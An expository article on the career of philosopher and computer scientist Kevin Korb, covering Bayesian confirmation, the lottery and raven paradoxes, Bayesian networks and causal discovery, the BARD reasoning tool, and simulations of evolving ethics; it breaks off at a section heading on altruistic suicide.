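# Kevin Korb: from philosophy of science to Bayesian artificial intelligence and machine ethics

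## Training in philosophy of science and the first papers, to 1994

Kevin B. Korb is a philosopher of science who made his career in computer science. He spent most of it at Monash University in Melbourne, where he and Ann Nicholson wrote the textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (2004). He also worked there on programs that infer causes from data and on computer simulations of the evolution of ethical behaviour. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Kevin Korb* page lists him as an honorary senior fellow in the School of Historical and Philosophical Studies.

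Korb received a first degree in philosophy from Berkeley in 1976 and a master's in computer science from Indiana University in 1981, according to his 2005 *Curriculum Vitae*. He then worked for seven years as a software engineer at Hewlett-Packard, Synapse Computer and Tandem Computers, and for two more as an education specialist at Tandem. Indiana awarded him a doctorate in philosophy of science in 1992, and that year he became a lecturer in Monash University's Department of Computer Science. He taught machine learning and Bayesian reasoning there from 1993 and causal reasoning from 1994.

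### Functionalism and the Chinese room

The earliest paper in the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Kevin B. Korb* page is *Searle's AI program* (Korb, 1991), which dates from his time as a doctoral student. It discusses the philosopher John Searle's case against artificial intelligence. The fourteen-page paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, a young journal that had printed a critique of Searle in 1989.

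Searle had published his argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the book and copies out the shapes it prescribes as his reply. To the Chinese speakers outside, the answers read like a native's, but the man still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle as saying that no computer "has anything the man does not have". He concluded that running a program could never be enough for understanding.

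Searle's wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and avoid the source of the injury. In principle, a state of silicon could fill that role just as a state of nerve tissue does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Chinese room argument most directly challenges the version of functionalism that treats minds as information-processing systems. By 1991 the argument was notorious enough for the computer scientist Pat Hayes to define cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it.

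The best-known functionalist reply to Searle is that understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, in which the man is only one component, like a processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what a single character meant. Functionalists reply that the man's failure to understand does not prove that the system he memorised understands nothing. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he counted the brain as one, but he held that a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's and that a program by itself lacks them. The two sides disagree over whether the right organisation is enough for understanding or whether the biology contributes something that no description of the organisation captures. Korb later described himself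 as a functionalist, and so held the kind of view Searle was attacking, but that does not settle which reply he favoured in 1991.

Korb and Patrick Wilken founded *Psyche*, an interdisciplinary journal of research on consciousness, in 1992, according to the *about us* page of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. *Psyche* was the association's official journal from 2007 to 2010. Wilken edited the journal until 2004, and Korb lists himself as associate editor for the 1999 and 2000 volumes. AuréHAL's *PSYCHE* entry gives a web address for the journal on Monash's computer science server.

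His role in the association itself is less clear. Air Power Australia's short biography, *Kevin B. Korb*, calls him a co-founder. Korb claims only to be "a founding member", and the ASSC history, which dates the society to 1994, does not list him among the six people who formed its first executive board in 1996. "Founding member" is therefore the safer description.

### Bayes' theorem and the dissertation

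Korb worked mainly on how a machine could learn from evidence. In his dissertation, *A Pragmatic Bayesian Platform for Automating Scientific Induction* (1992), he took Bayesian confirmation theory, an account of how evidence supports hypotheses, as the general standard for learning from experience. He argued that any artificial system that is to learn about its world should therefore make some use of the theory.

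Bayesian reasoning treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the theorem reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability, the degree of belief in H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the degree of belief afterwards. Suppose that 10 pumps in every 100 have a worn bearing, and that 80% of worn pumps rattle, compared with 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 pumps, 8 worn ones and 9 sound ones will rattle, so a mechanic who hears a rattle should raise the probability of a worn bearing from 10% to 8/17, or about 47%. In terms of odds, a worn pump is eight times as likely to rattle as a sound one, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 8 to 9.

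The dissertation changed the usual Bayesian theory with a working program in mind. Korb made the Bayesian rules defeasible, meaning they hold by default but give way in certain contexts, so that a system could combine them with other kinds of inference. He also took seriously the need for meaningful priors. A mechanic can start from workshop records, but nobody has records of how often new scientific hypotheses turn out true, and a program cannot apply Bayes' theorem without a starting probability.

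The remaining change was meant to reduce computation. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, so Korb proposed using causal networks, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. He also proposed letting the program accept a sufficiently probable hypothesis as true and reason from it without tracking the probabilities. People do this all the time, but it is difficult to say when it is legitimate.

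### The lottery paradox

In *The Collapse of Collective Defeat*, Korb (1992) approached that difficulty by attacking what he called logicism in AI. Logicists held that an intelligent system needs a vast store of knowledge and that only formal logics could represent it. In standard logic, new facts never overturn a conclusion. But a person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then takes it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Researchers therefore devised logics with default rules, which permit plausible conclusions until something defeats them.

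The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows a problem with such rules. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. A reasoner who accepts everything with a probability of at least 0.99 will accept that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket wins, but the reasoner knows that one does. The same contradiction arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

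The same problem arises outside gambling. Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, repeats David Poole's example in which every kind of bird is exceptional in some way. Emus and penguins do not fly, for instance, and hummingbirds are unusually small. If Tweety is a bird, defaults about typical birds rule out each kind, which implies that Tweety belongs to none of them.

John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who was building his own reasoning program, proposed a remedy he called collective defeat. In his system, a high probability supplies a prima facie reason for a belief, one that stands unless something defeats it. When a reasoner has equally good reasons for each of several propositions that cannot all be true, and removing any one of them would end the conflict, the reasoner should believe none of them. In the lottery, the belief that the other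 999 tickets lose implies that ticket 1 wins, which is as good an argument against "ticket 1 loses" as the odds are for it. The same goes for every ticket, so the reasoner suspends judgement on all of them and cannot conclude that any given ticket will lose. Yet *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* treats that conclusion as an extremely reasonable case for default reasoning, since anyone who buys a ticket should carry on expecting not to win.

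Korb thought the consequences were far worse than that, because "one can 'lotterize' just about any inductive inference problem". His argument, as Doerpmund sets it out, can be illustrated with a bird that has a 0.99 probability of being able to fly. Adding details about the bird divides that possibility into 990 cases, each with a probability of 0.001, and divides the possibility that it cannot fly into 10 cases of the same probability. Exactly one of the 1,000 cases is true, and each is almost certainly false, as with the tickets in a lottery. Under collective defeat, the reasoner cannot reject any case, including the ten in which the bird cannot fly. But believing that the bird can fly means rejecting those ten, so the reasoner must give up that belief and, by the same argument, nearly every other ordinary conclusion from evidence.

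Doerpmund considers the argument mistaken because collective defeat applies only to a minimal conflicting set. Once the reasoner believes that the bird flies, the ten flightless cases are ruled out and the other 990 form a smaller lottery. The reasoner suspends judgement about those 990 and keeps the belief that the bird flies. If that belief was never warranted, Korb's argument was not needed to remove it.

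This reply has some merit, but it accepts "the bird flies" before considering the lottery, and the probabilities don't justify that order. "The bird flies" has a probability of 0.99, lower than the 0.999 of each of the thousand statements that the rule refuses to accept. Pollock's rule needs some further principle about which conclusions come first. Korb's case shows that this principle is missing, even if it does not refute the whole theory.

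In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) acknowledged that existing theories, including his own, tended to mishandle certain cases, and proposed a repair. He wanted to distinguish lotteries from the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in a book but also believes, from experience, that the book contains a mistake. Under collective defeat, the author would not be justified in believing any of the statements. According to Doerpmund, Pollock's solution was that the claims that particular lottery tickets will lose count against each other, since each losing ticket improves the chances of the rest, while the statements in a book support each other.

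Doerpmund answers with a lottery in which one draw in a hundred has no winner. With 1,000 tickets, the probability that somebody wins starts at 0.99 and falls to about 0.09 after 999 tickets have lost. Each loss still makes the remaining tickets less likely to lose, but together the losses undermine the belief that somebody wins, which made the lottery paradoxical. Pollock's test therefore misclassifies this case.

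Later work has supported Korb's suspicion of such rules. *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson 2006) examined formal solutions on which high probability warrants acceptance unless a defeating condition holds. It showed that a broad class of them is trivial, because they reduce to the claim that a probability of 1 is enough for acceptance. Korb's suspicion did not lead him to abandon acceptance, which his dissertation still used to supplement Bayesian reasoning.

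### Hempel's ravens

Korb's 1994 paper "Infinitely Many Resolutions of Hempel's Paradox", which Philosophie.ch lists in the proceedings of a conference on reasoning about knowledge, concerns a puzzle about evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel started from two plausible assumptions. The first is that an instance of a generalization confirms it, so a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". The second is that whatever confirms a statement also confirms any logically equivalent statement. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a white shoe is an instance of the latter. A white shoe therefore confirms that all ravens are black, which seems absurd.

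In the standard Bayesian answer, a white shoe is evidence that all ravens are black, but far weaker evidence than a black raven. Imagine a world of 1,000,000 things, of which 100 are ravens and 900,000 are not black. Compare the hypothesis that all the ravens are black with a rival that only 50 are. A thing picked at random is twice as likely to be a black raven under the hypothesis as under the rival, so finding one doubles the odds. For a non-black thing that is not a raven, the ratio is 900,000 to 899,950. If the hypothesis and its rival start out equally probable, a black raven raises the probability of the hypothesis to 67%, and a white shoe raises it to 50.0014%.

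Korb's treatment was also Bayesian, but more radical. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if it is false. The second probability depends on which rival hypotheses are considered and how much weight each has. A suitable choice of rivals can give the ratio any value, which seems to be what "infinitely many" in the title refers to.

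The statistician I. J. Good had earlier devised examples of this kind, and the world above can be adapted into one. If the rival world instead has 1,000 ravens, 999 black and one white, a random pick is about ten times as likely to turn up a black raven there as in the world with 100 ravens, all of them black. Seeing a black raven then lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%.

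So Hempel's first assumption must be dropped. "We should well and truly forget about positive instance confirmation", Korb concluded, calling it a by-product of Bayesian confirmation which no purely qualitative theory could adequately replace. His argument did not rely on the confirmation from white shoes being negligible, as the standard answer does, so his position is less exposed to a recent objection. Karmon (2026) shows that, without severe restrictions on the priors, all the non-black non-ravens a person expects to see together provide confirmation that is not negligible compared with that from all the expected black ravens. The first pair of worlds is an example. If the hypothesis is true, a million random picks with replacement should yield about 100 black ravens, which multiply the odds by 2 to the power 100, and about 900,000 non-black other things, which multiply them by roughly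 2 to the power 72.

It still leaves a harder question, especially for anyone who wants to automate science, about where the rivals come from and what prior weight each should have. In acknowledgements reproduced in Exaly's *Kevin B Korb* (2024) list, Korb thanked several people for comments, including his Monash colleague Chris Wallace. Under Wallace's minimum message length principle, the best hypothesis is the one that allows the shortest message stating both the hypothesis and the data.

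## Bayesian networks, causal discovery and the work with Ann Nicholson

Korb's dissertation had proposed causal networks as a way to reduce computation, and at Monash they became his main subject. His closest collaborator there was Ann Nicholson, a computer scientist whose Oxford doctorate was on dynamic belief networks. "Belief network" is an older name for a Bayesian network. A dynamic one repeats the same variables at successive moments, so a robot can use it to track a moving object, for example. Korb and Nicholson wrote *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* together and co-wrote *Evolving Ethics* with others.

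### The lung-cancer network

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables without forming a cycle, with a probability table for each variable given its direct parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The textbook introduces the idea with a patient who is short of breath and fears lung cancer. Arora and Hazan (2016), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Part 2*, used the same example to teach the subject at Princeton. Arrows run from pollution and smoking to cancer, and from cancer to the X-ray result and to shortness of breath. One patient in ten has had high exposure to pollution and three in ten smoke. The table for cancer reads:

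| Pollution | Smoker | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 0.05 |
| High | No | 0.02 |
| Low | Yes | 0.03 |
| Low | No | 0.001 |

An X-ray is positive with probability 0.90 if the patient has cancer and 0.20 otherwise. The corresponding probabilities for shortness of breath are 0.65 and 0.30. The network needs ten probabilities, whereas a full table for its five yes-or-no variables needs 31.

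Before any tests, the probability of cancer is the average of the four rows, weighted by how common each kind of patient is:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0116

A positive X-ray is 4.5 times as likely with cancer as without it, and by Bayes' theorem it raises the probability of cancer to about 0.050. The probability stays low because patients without cancer far outnumber those with it, and so produce most of the positive X-rays. If the patient also has shortness of breath, the probability rises to about 0.10.

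Evidence about one cause can also change the probability of another. A firm diagnosis of cancer raises the probability that the patient had high pollution exposure from 0.10 to 0.25. If the doctor then learns that the patient smokes, that probability drops to 0.16, because smoking partly explains the cancer. Researchers call this effect explaining away, and people find it hard to reason about correctly without help.

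The choice of variables limits the answers a network can give. Korb and Nicholson point out that their small network cannot give the probability of tuberculosis or bronchitis, because it has no node for either, and that it treats heavy and light smokers alike.

### Observing and intervening

Now suppose someone forges the X-ray so that it is positive whether or not the patient has cancer. The probability of cancer should stay at 0.0116. The forgery is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside the system. To work out its effects, one deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the network alone. Without the arrow from cancer to the X-ray, the X-ray carries no information about cancer. Interventions still affect variables downstream. If nobody smoked, the probability of cancer would fall to 0.0029, provided the arrows in the network are causal.

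Many real interventions are less thorough than this forgery. If the forger replaces a random half of the films with positive ones, patients with cancer are still somewhat more likely to have a positive film, so a positive film raises the probability of cancer to 0.018. Korb took up such differences in *Varieties of causal intervention* (2004), a conference paper with Nicholson and two other colleagues. The paper distinguished interventions partly by how much the result still depends on the variable's existing causes. Replacing half of the films weakens that dependence, and forging all of them removes it.

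### Learning causes from data

So far the arrows have come from medical knowledge. Causal discovery uses algorithms to infer them from data, sometimes with the help of prior knowledge. The best-known method is Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour's PC algorithm. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that a statistical test finds independent, either outright or given the values of some other variables. Then it tries to work out the directions of the remaining links.

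The lung-cancer example shows how to infer causal direction from data without experiments. Pollution and smoking are independent in the whole population but related among cancer patients, because of explaining away. That pattern arises only if both arrows point into cancer. Often, though, the data are not enough to determine the direction. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C become independent once B is known, and the same holds if B causes both A and C. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021), a late paper by Korb and two colleagues, calls such graphs Markov equivalent, the standard term for graphs that entail exactly the same conditional independencies.

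Korb and Chris Wallace took a different route. Wallace had held Monash's foundation chair of information science since 1968, and Monash University's *Emeritus Professors* page describes minimum message length (MML) as the work he was best known for. Instead of running a series of independence tests, an MML program scores each whole graph by the length in bits of its message, which states the graph and then the data encoded with its help:

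length = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

H is the hypothesis (the graph and its probability tables) and D is the data. The first term is long for complicated hypotheses and the second is long for hypotheses that fit the data badly, so the shortest message balances simplicity against fit.

In the scheme that Wallace and Korb used to encode a graph in bits, the sender lists the variables with causes before effects, then uses one bit for each pair to state whether an arrow connects them. The variables in the lung-cancer graph can be listed in 120 orders, but four of them suit the graph equally well, so stating the order takes log₂(120/4), or about 5 bits. The ten pairs take another 10 bits.

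A smaller example shows how the program uses the score to decide whether to include an arrow. Suppose that half of 1,000 workers work nights, and that 60% of the night workers sleep badly, compared with 40% of the day workers. Without an arrow between the two facts, stating how each worker sleeps takes one bit, or 1,000 bits in total. With an arrow, the total is about 971. The arrow itself needs one bit for its direction and about 5 bits for an extra number in the table, so including it makes the message about 23 bits shorter. With only 100 workers and the same percentages, the arrow would save 3 bits but need more than 4, so the program would leave it out. In both cases, the message is equally long whichever way the arrow points, so the program cannot determine whether night work causes bad sleep or the reverse.

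This also gave a practical answer to a question Korb's paper on Hempel's ravens had left open, about where rival hypotheses and their prior probabilities come from. The rivals are all the graphs that the variables allow, and a graph with a shorter description has a higher prior. If an expert is confident of a certain arrow, the code can be designed to give graphs containing that arrow shorter descriptions. The answer holds only for variables that somebody has already chosen to measure. Wallace and Korb published an early version of the method in 1996, and it grew into the program CaMML.

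### The dispute over causal discovery

In 1996 the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman attacked the approach to causal discovery developed by Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines. They still described it as "fatally flawed" in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999). Their main objections were that the theorems behind the algorithms have no implications for samples of any realistic size, and that the worked examples meant to show the algorithms succeeding showed them failing.

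The lung-cancer network illustrates why the complaint about samples is serious. With unlimited data, the PC algorithm could recover every arrow in the network. But a sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 12 with cancer. About 3 of those 12 would have had high exposure to pollution, compared with about 1 if pollution made no difference. No test can reliably tell 3 from 1 in a single sample, so the algorithm would probably miss the arrow from pollution to cancer.

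Korb and Wallace (1997) defended causal discovery in *In search of the philosopher's stone*, published in the journal that had carried the attack. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) answered separately in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Freedman and Humphreys were not persuaded, and wrote in 1999 that claims to have built a rigorous engine for inferring causes from associations were "premature at best".

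Korb knew that small samples were a problem, and published studies of causal discovery with weak links and little data in 1996 and 1997. MML partly addresses the problem, because its score applies to the data at hand and does not rely on a guarantee about unlimited data. Yet in the example of the 100 workers, the program leaves out an arrow that may well be real. Leaving it out is sensible given so little evidence, but if the arrow is real, the program has failed to discover a cause.

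Later tests have partly supported the critics. In *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?*, Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2018) took four published networks built from expert knowledge, on violence among discharged psychiatric patients, reoffending by released prisoners, football results and the London rental market. They ran 14 discovery algorithms on data for the same variables, with between 300 and 953 cases in the three real datasets. The algorithms' graphs had much better statistical scores, but the experts' graphs predicted the outcomes of interest more accurately. CaMML was not among the 14, so the result is not direct evidence against MML, but it does show that a good fit to a small dataset can be a poor guide to the true graph.

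Another objection is to faithfulness, the assumption that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence. A drug might lower blood pressure directly and raise it by the same amount through a side effect. The drug and blood pressure would then be uncorrelated, and an algorithm that relies on faithfulness would produce a model in which neither affects the other.

Korb and the philosopher Erik Nyberg showed in 2006 how interventions can solve this problem, at least in networks where every effect is linear. Suppose an experimenter nudges patients' blood pressure up or down at random, without cancelling the drug's influence, and then compares patients with the same resulting blood pressure and the same degree of side effect. Among these patients, those who got a larger upward nudge must have had something else holding their pressure down. If the drug lowers blood pressure directly,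 they will tend to have taken more of it. If it doesn't, the nudge and the dose will be unrelated. Repeating this for each variable identifies a single graph from the candidates. For n variables, this requires n interventions and a number of independence tests that grows roughly as n².

Nyberg and Korb (2006), in *Informative Interventions*, call such nudges "underwhelming" because they never overwhelm the other influences. They also extend the result to variables with a limited number of values. In those networks, two variables can be independent even when only one path connects them. For example, if a switch changes a lamp from red to green, and a sensor registers only whether the lamp is lit, then the switch affects the lamp and the lamp affects the sensor, but the switch and the sensor are independent.

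The result is strong, but the proof for linear networks makes demanding assumptions: perfect data, no hidden variables and interventions that each affect exactly one variable. It resolves the worry about faithfulness for people who can run experiments, but not the complaint about sample size.

### Machine learning as philosophy of science

The dispute was about what counts as a sound scientific method, so Korb saw it as a matter for machine learning as well as philosophy. In September 2001 he organised a workshop in Freiburg called *Machine Learning as Experimental Philosophy of Science*. Korb (2004) introduced a journal issue on the theme with *Machine Learning as Philosophy of Science*, which argued that both fields study strategies of induction, one in algorithms and the other in the practice of scientists. He expected the two disciplines to merge, and wrote that they "are, in large measure,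 one, at least in principle", a passage that Pelillo and Scantamburlo quote in a tutorial.

Causal discovery suits this view well. A philosopher can leave a rule for inferring causes vague, but a programmer has to state it exactly. Anyone can then run the program on simulated data with known causes and count its mistakes. MML similarly makes the advice to prefer simple theories exact by measuring simplicity in bits.

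The claim goes too far if it covers the whole of philosophy of science. Philosophers also ask whether successful theories describe unobservable things truly or only predict well, and no learning algorithm addresses that question. The experimental part also has a weakness, since Constantinou and colleagues concluded that results on simulated data are a poor guide to how algorithms perform on real data.

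### The textbook, the company and the blogs

*Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2004, with a second edition in 2010. Both editions start with probability and small networks like the one above, then cover algorithms for updating a network, decision networks, which add actions and the value of their outcomes, and learning networks from data. The second edition adds a chapter on using networks for classification, and more on interventions and on evaluating discovery programs. Korb and Nicholson supply files for many of the example networks on the book's web page, including one for monitoring intensive-care patients and one about whether a missing car has been stolen or taken out by the owner's daughter.

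The last part of *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* covers building networks with experts' help, a topic that most theoretical treatments skip. The relevant chapter divides the job into deciding what the variables are and what values they take, how the arrows run, and what the probabilities are. A decision network also needs the available actions and people's preferences. Korb and Nicholson advise starting with a few variables around the one that matters most, then adding a few more at a time, with experts checking each round.

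Korb and Nicholson took these methods outside the university through a company, Bayesian Intelligence, whose website hosts the book's page. The company's work includes training, with a standard two-day course. The Australasian Bayesian Network Modelling Society, a professional body for people who build such networks, runs conferences.

Korb wrote for the company's blog and started a personal one, BayesianWatch. He said the company's blog covered Bayesian technology and methods, while his own analysed arguments from a Bayesian point of view. An early BayesianWatch post responded to a post on the company's blog about Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. At her trial, an expert witness put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. Even if that figure had been right, it would not have been the probability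 that she was innocent. Double infant murder is also extremely rare, and a Bayesian would compare the probabilities of the two explanations.

### BARD

The BARD project (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) combined Korb's interest in arguments with Nicholson's interest in building networks with experts. Korb led the project at Monash, with partners in Britain. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it to produce software that would help analysts reason better and explain their conclusions in writing.

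*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a web application for small groups with no background in Bayesian networks. Users explore the problem, choose variables, draw arrows between them, fill in probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report, and can return to an earlier step at any time. The group follows a version of the Delphi method, in which members work anonymously and can't see the others' answers before submitting their own. This is meant to stop the group from following its most forceful member. A facilitator can merge the results, and the software drafts some explanatory text from the finished network.

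A training problem concerns Sam, a swimmer who tests positive for a banned drug. One swimmer in a hundred cheats. The test misses 5% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest athletes. The first positive result raises the probability that Sam cheated from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Learning that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test then lowers the probability to 49%, below the 98% that the rules require for a ban.

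Korb and his colleagues tested the whole system in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to a control group of 58 who worked alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks the participants wrote reports on three problems. One involved explaining away, and another involved evidence that was not independent. Markers awarded points for correct answers and for specific observations in the reasoning. The researchers did not tell the markers which group each report came from, although BARD's report template could reveal it.

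On average the teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals 17%. The gaps on the three problems were 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 times the standard deviation of the control group (Glass's Δ). IARPA's target for this phase was 0.25 on a similar measure. About half of the participants dropped out, at similar rates in both groups. To check whether the look of BARD's reports had swayed the markers, the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the opposite group and found no effect on the scores.

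The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from the networks, because the BARD users also had teammates. No groups worked with ordinary software, although Korb's team thought such groups would have been highly unlikely to win. In an earlier experiment in London, people using BARD alone earned 48% of the points, compared with 32% for their controls, a gap of 0.8 on the same scale. The Monash team took its own average of 1.7 as some evidence that teamwork adds to the benefit of the networks. That evidence is weak, since the lone users in London scored higher than the teams in Melbourne, and the gap in Melbourne was larger mainly because its control group did so badly. The London participants also worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers, as acknowledged in the paper.

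The problems favoured BARD because the researchers chose ones well suited to Bayesian networks and stated the exact probabilities in the text. An intelligence analyst usually has to estimate these probabilities, and a network does not correct bad estimates. The team had also expected BARD's lead to grow when the problems became harder in their second week, but it grew slightly in one case and not at all in the other.

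*BARD* (Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the system in full. It limits its claim to "suitable problems", a qualification missing from the abstract of the 2020 version. The project also led to a three-year study, funded by the Australian Research Council, of how software can explain a Bayesian network's conclusions to its users.

### Moral graphs

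*The difficulty of being moral* (Li, Allison and Korb, 2021), a late paper of Korb's, is purely about the mathematics of networks, despite a title that suggests ethics. One turns a Bayesian network into its moral graph by linking any two unlinked parents of the same child and then removing the arrowheads. The name is a joke about marrying the parents. In the lung-cancer network, moralising adds a link between pollution and smoking.

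The construction matters for causal discovery because a variable's neighbours in the moral graph are its Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. Some programs learn each variable's blanket separately and then try to combine the blankets into one network, which may not be possible. For example, four variables might form a ring, with each variable's blanket consisting of the two beside it. A Bayesian network has no directed cycles, so at least one of its variables has no outgoing arrows. All of that variable's neighbours are its parents, so moralising would link them to one another. In the ring, no variable has neighbours that are linked to each other, so no Bayesian network could have produced it.

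Checking this can be very hard in larger graphs. Li, Korb and Allison (2019), in *The Complexity of Morality*, proved that it can be done in polynomial time if no variable has more than four neighbours, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the graph. If variables can have five or more, the problem is NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known. Research on moral graphs continues. *An Algebraic Approach to Moralisation and Triangulation of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) studies moralisation together with triangulation, a transformation in the other direction, from graphs without arrows to graphs with them.

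## Simulating the evolution of ethics, 2001 to 2010

To study ethics itself, Korb used artificial life simulations, in which simple computer agents live, reproduce, mutate and die. The main result was the book *Evolving Ethics: The New Science of Good and Evil* (2010), which he wrote with Steven Mascaro, Nicholson and Owen Woodberry. They wanted to know when behaviour such as self-sacrifice can evolve, and whether a population is better or worse off for having it.

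The work began at Monash around 2001, when Mascaro finished a master's thesis on evolutionary ethics and published the first experiments with Korb and Nicholson. They followed Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s ran computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The book grew out of two doctoral theses, according to Rob Stocker, who reviewed it for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Korb was the main supervisor of Woodberry's thesis, *Evolutionary biology in silico*, which earned Woodberry his doctorate in 2014, after the book came out.

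### The simulated world

Mazreku (2022), in *Overview of Computational Ethics*, describes the simulation as a square grid where the agents live. Food appears at a rate the experimenter sets, either constant or rising and falling to imitate seasons. Time passes in cycles, and in each cycle the program gives every agent a chance to act, in random order.

An agent's health is a number that starts with whatever the parents invest in their offspring. Eating raises it a lot, resting raises it a little, and some actions reduce it. An agent dies when its health runs out, when it has an accident, or when it reaches a maximum age that the program draws at random at its birth. Agents can observe, for example, their own health and age and how much food is nearby. They can eat, move, rest and reproduce, and some experiments add further actions.

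Each agent chooses its actions using inherited rules, such as "if food is within reach and health is below 50, eat". A child of two parents gets a mixture of their rules, with occasional random mutations, and can also inherit the mutation rate. Agents with poor rules die early or leave few offspring, so better rules spread without anyone designing them. Newborns normally appear next to a parent, so neighbours are often relatives. The experimenters can remove the effects of kinship by scattering newborns across the grid.

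### Measuring right and wrong

Korb and his co-authors judged these worlds by act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. They wrote the value of an act a as:

v(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ(oⱼ) × p(oⱼ | a)

Here p(oⱼ | a) is the probability that act a leads to outcome oⱼ, and uᵢ(oⱼ) is the utility of that outcome for agent i. Suppose an agent could eat a piece of food worth 5 units to it, or leave it for a hungrier neighbour who would gain 10. If the neighbour has an 80% chance of reaching the food before it rots, leaving it has an expected utility of 8 units, compared with 5 for eating it, so a utilitarian would leave it.

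The four authors thought act utilitarianism was the correct theory. They also called it "the only ethical system" that lets an experimenter score a simulation as better or worse. They argued that duties and virtues depend on the meanings of words, so a program would have to understand language before it could apply them.

Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, strongly disagrees. A Kantian agent could simulate a world in which everyone does what it is considering, and a just agent could have a 70% chance of refusing to cheat. He had already programmed agents with varying self-control in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (2019). These proposals avoid the problem of language, but the Kantian agent still needs some way to judge the world it simulates. Lasquety-Reyes tentatively suggests that this world should be sustainable and balanced, which is again a test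 of outcomes.

To assess a kind of act, the Monash group compared total utility between a batch of simulations in which agents could perform it and a batch in which they could not. Act utilitarianism strictly concerns single acts, and the book mentions a more faithful method, copying the simulation at the moment of the act and letting the act happen in only one copy. The authors considered this impractical and were more interested in kinds of act anyway. As Lasquety-Reyes points out, this focus brings them close to rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by the rule it follows.

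Totals also depend on how many agents there are. A hundred agents with 50 units each have a larger total than sixty with 80 each, though each of the sixty is better off. This matters here because suicide, rape and abortion can all change the size of a population.

### Ageing

Ageing puzzles evolutionary biologists because it reduces an individual's chances of reproducing, so selection should work against it. The usual theories treat it as a side effect of other processes. In *A Simulation Study of the Evolution of Aging*, Woodberry, Korb and Nicholson (2006) proposed that ageing can benefit a group by keeping its members genetically diverse. If individuals die sooner, new combinations of genes replace them faster, and a disease adapted to one generation may do less well against the next.

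They tested this with competing groups of hosts and diseases that evolved in response to each other. In the journal version, Woodberry, Korb and Nicholson (2007) reported that ageing evolved under some conditions because it was beneficial, and under others for different reasons. According to Stocker's summary of the book's four ageing experiments, groups with shorter lives were more diverse.

Many biologists distrust explanations based on the good of the group, because a selfish mutant inside the group should outbreed its neighbours. The Monash team answered that group selection depends on kin selection. An individual's genes can spread through its relatives, and members of a group that live near each other are mostly relatives.

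The experimenters built in the diseases and the separate groups, and found that ageing can be adaptive under these conditions, which refutes the claim that adaptive ageing is impossible. *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* describes a separate spatial model, with consumers and resources in place of hosts and diseases, in which selection also favoured shorter lifespans. Whether real animals age for this reason is still disputed, and Mc Auley's review discusses adaptive theories as alternatives to the classic ones.

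### Altruistic suicide

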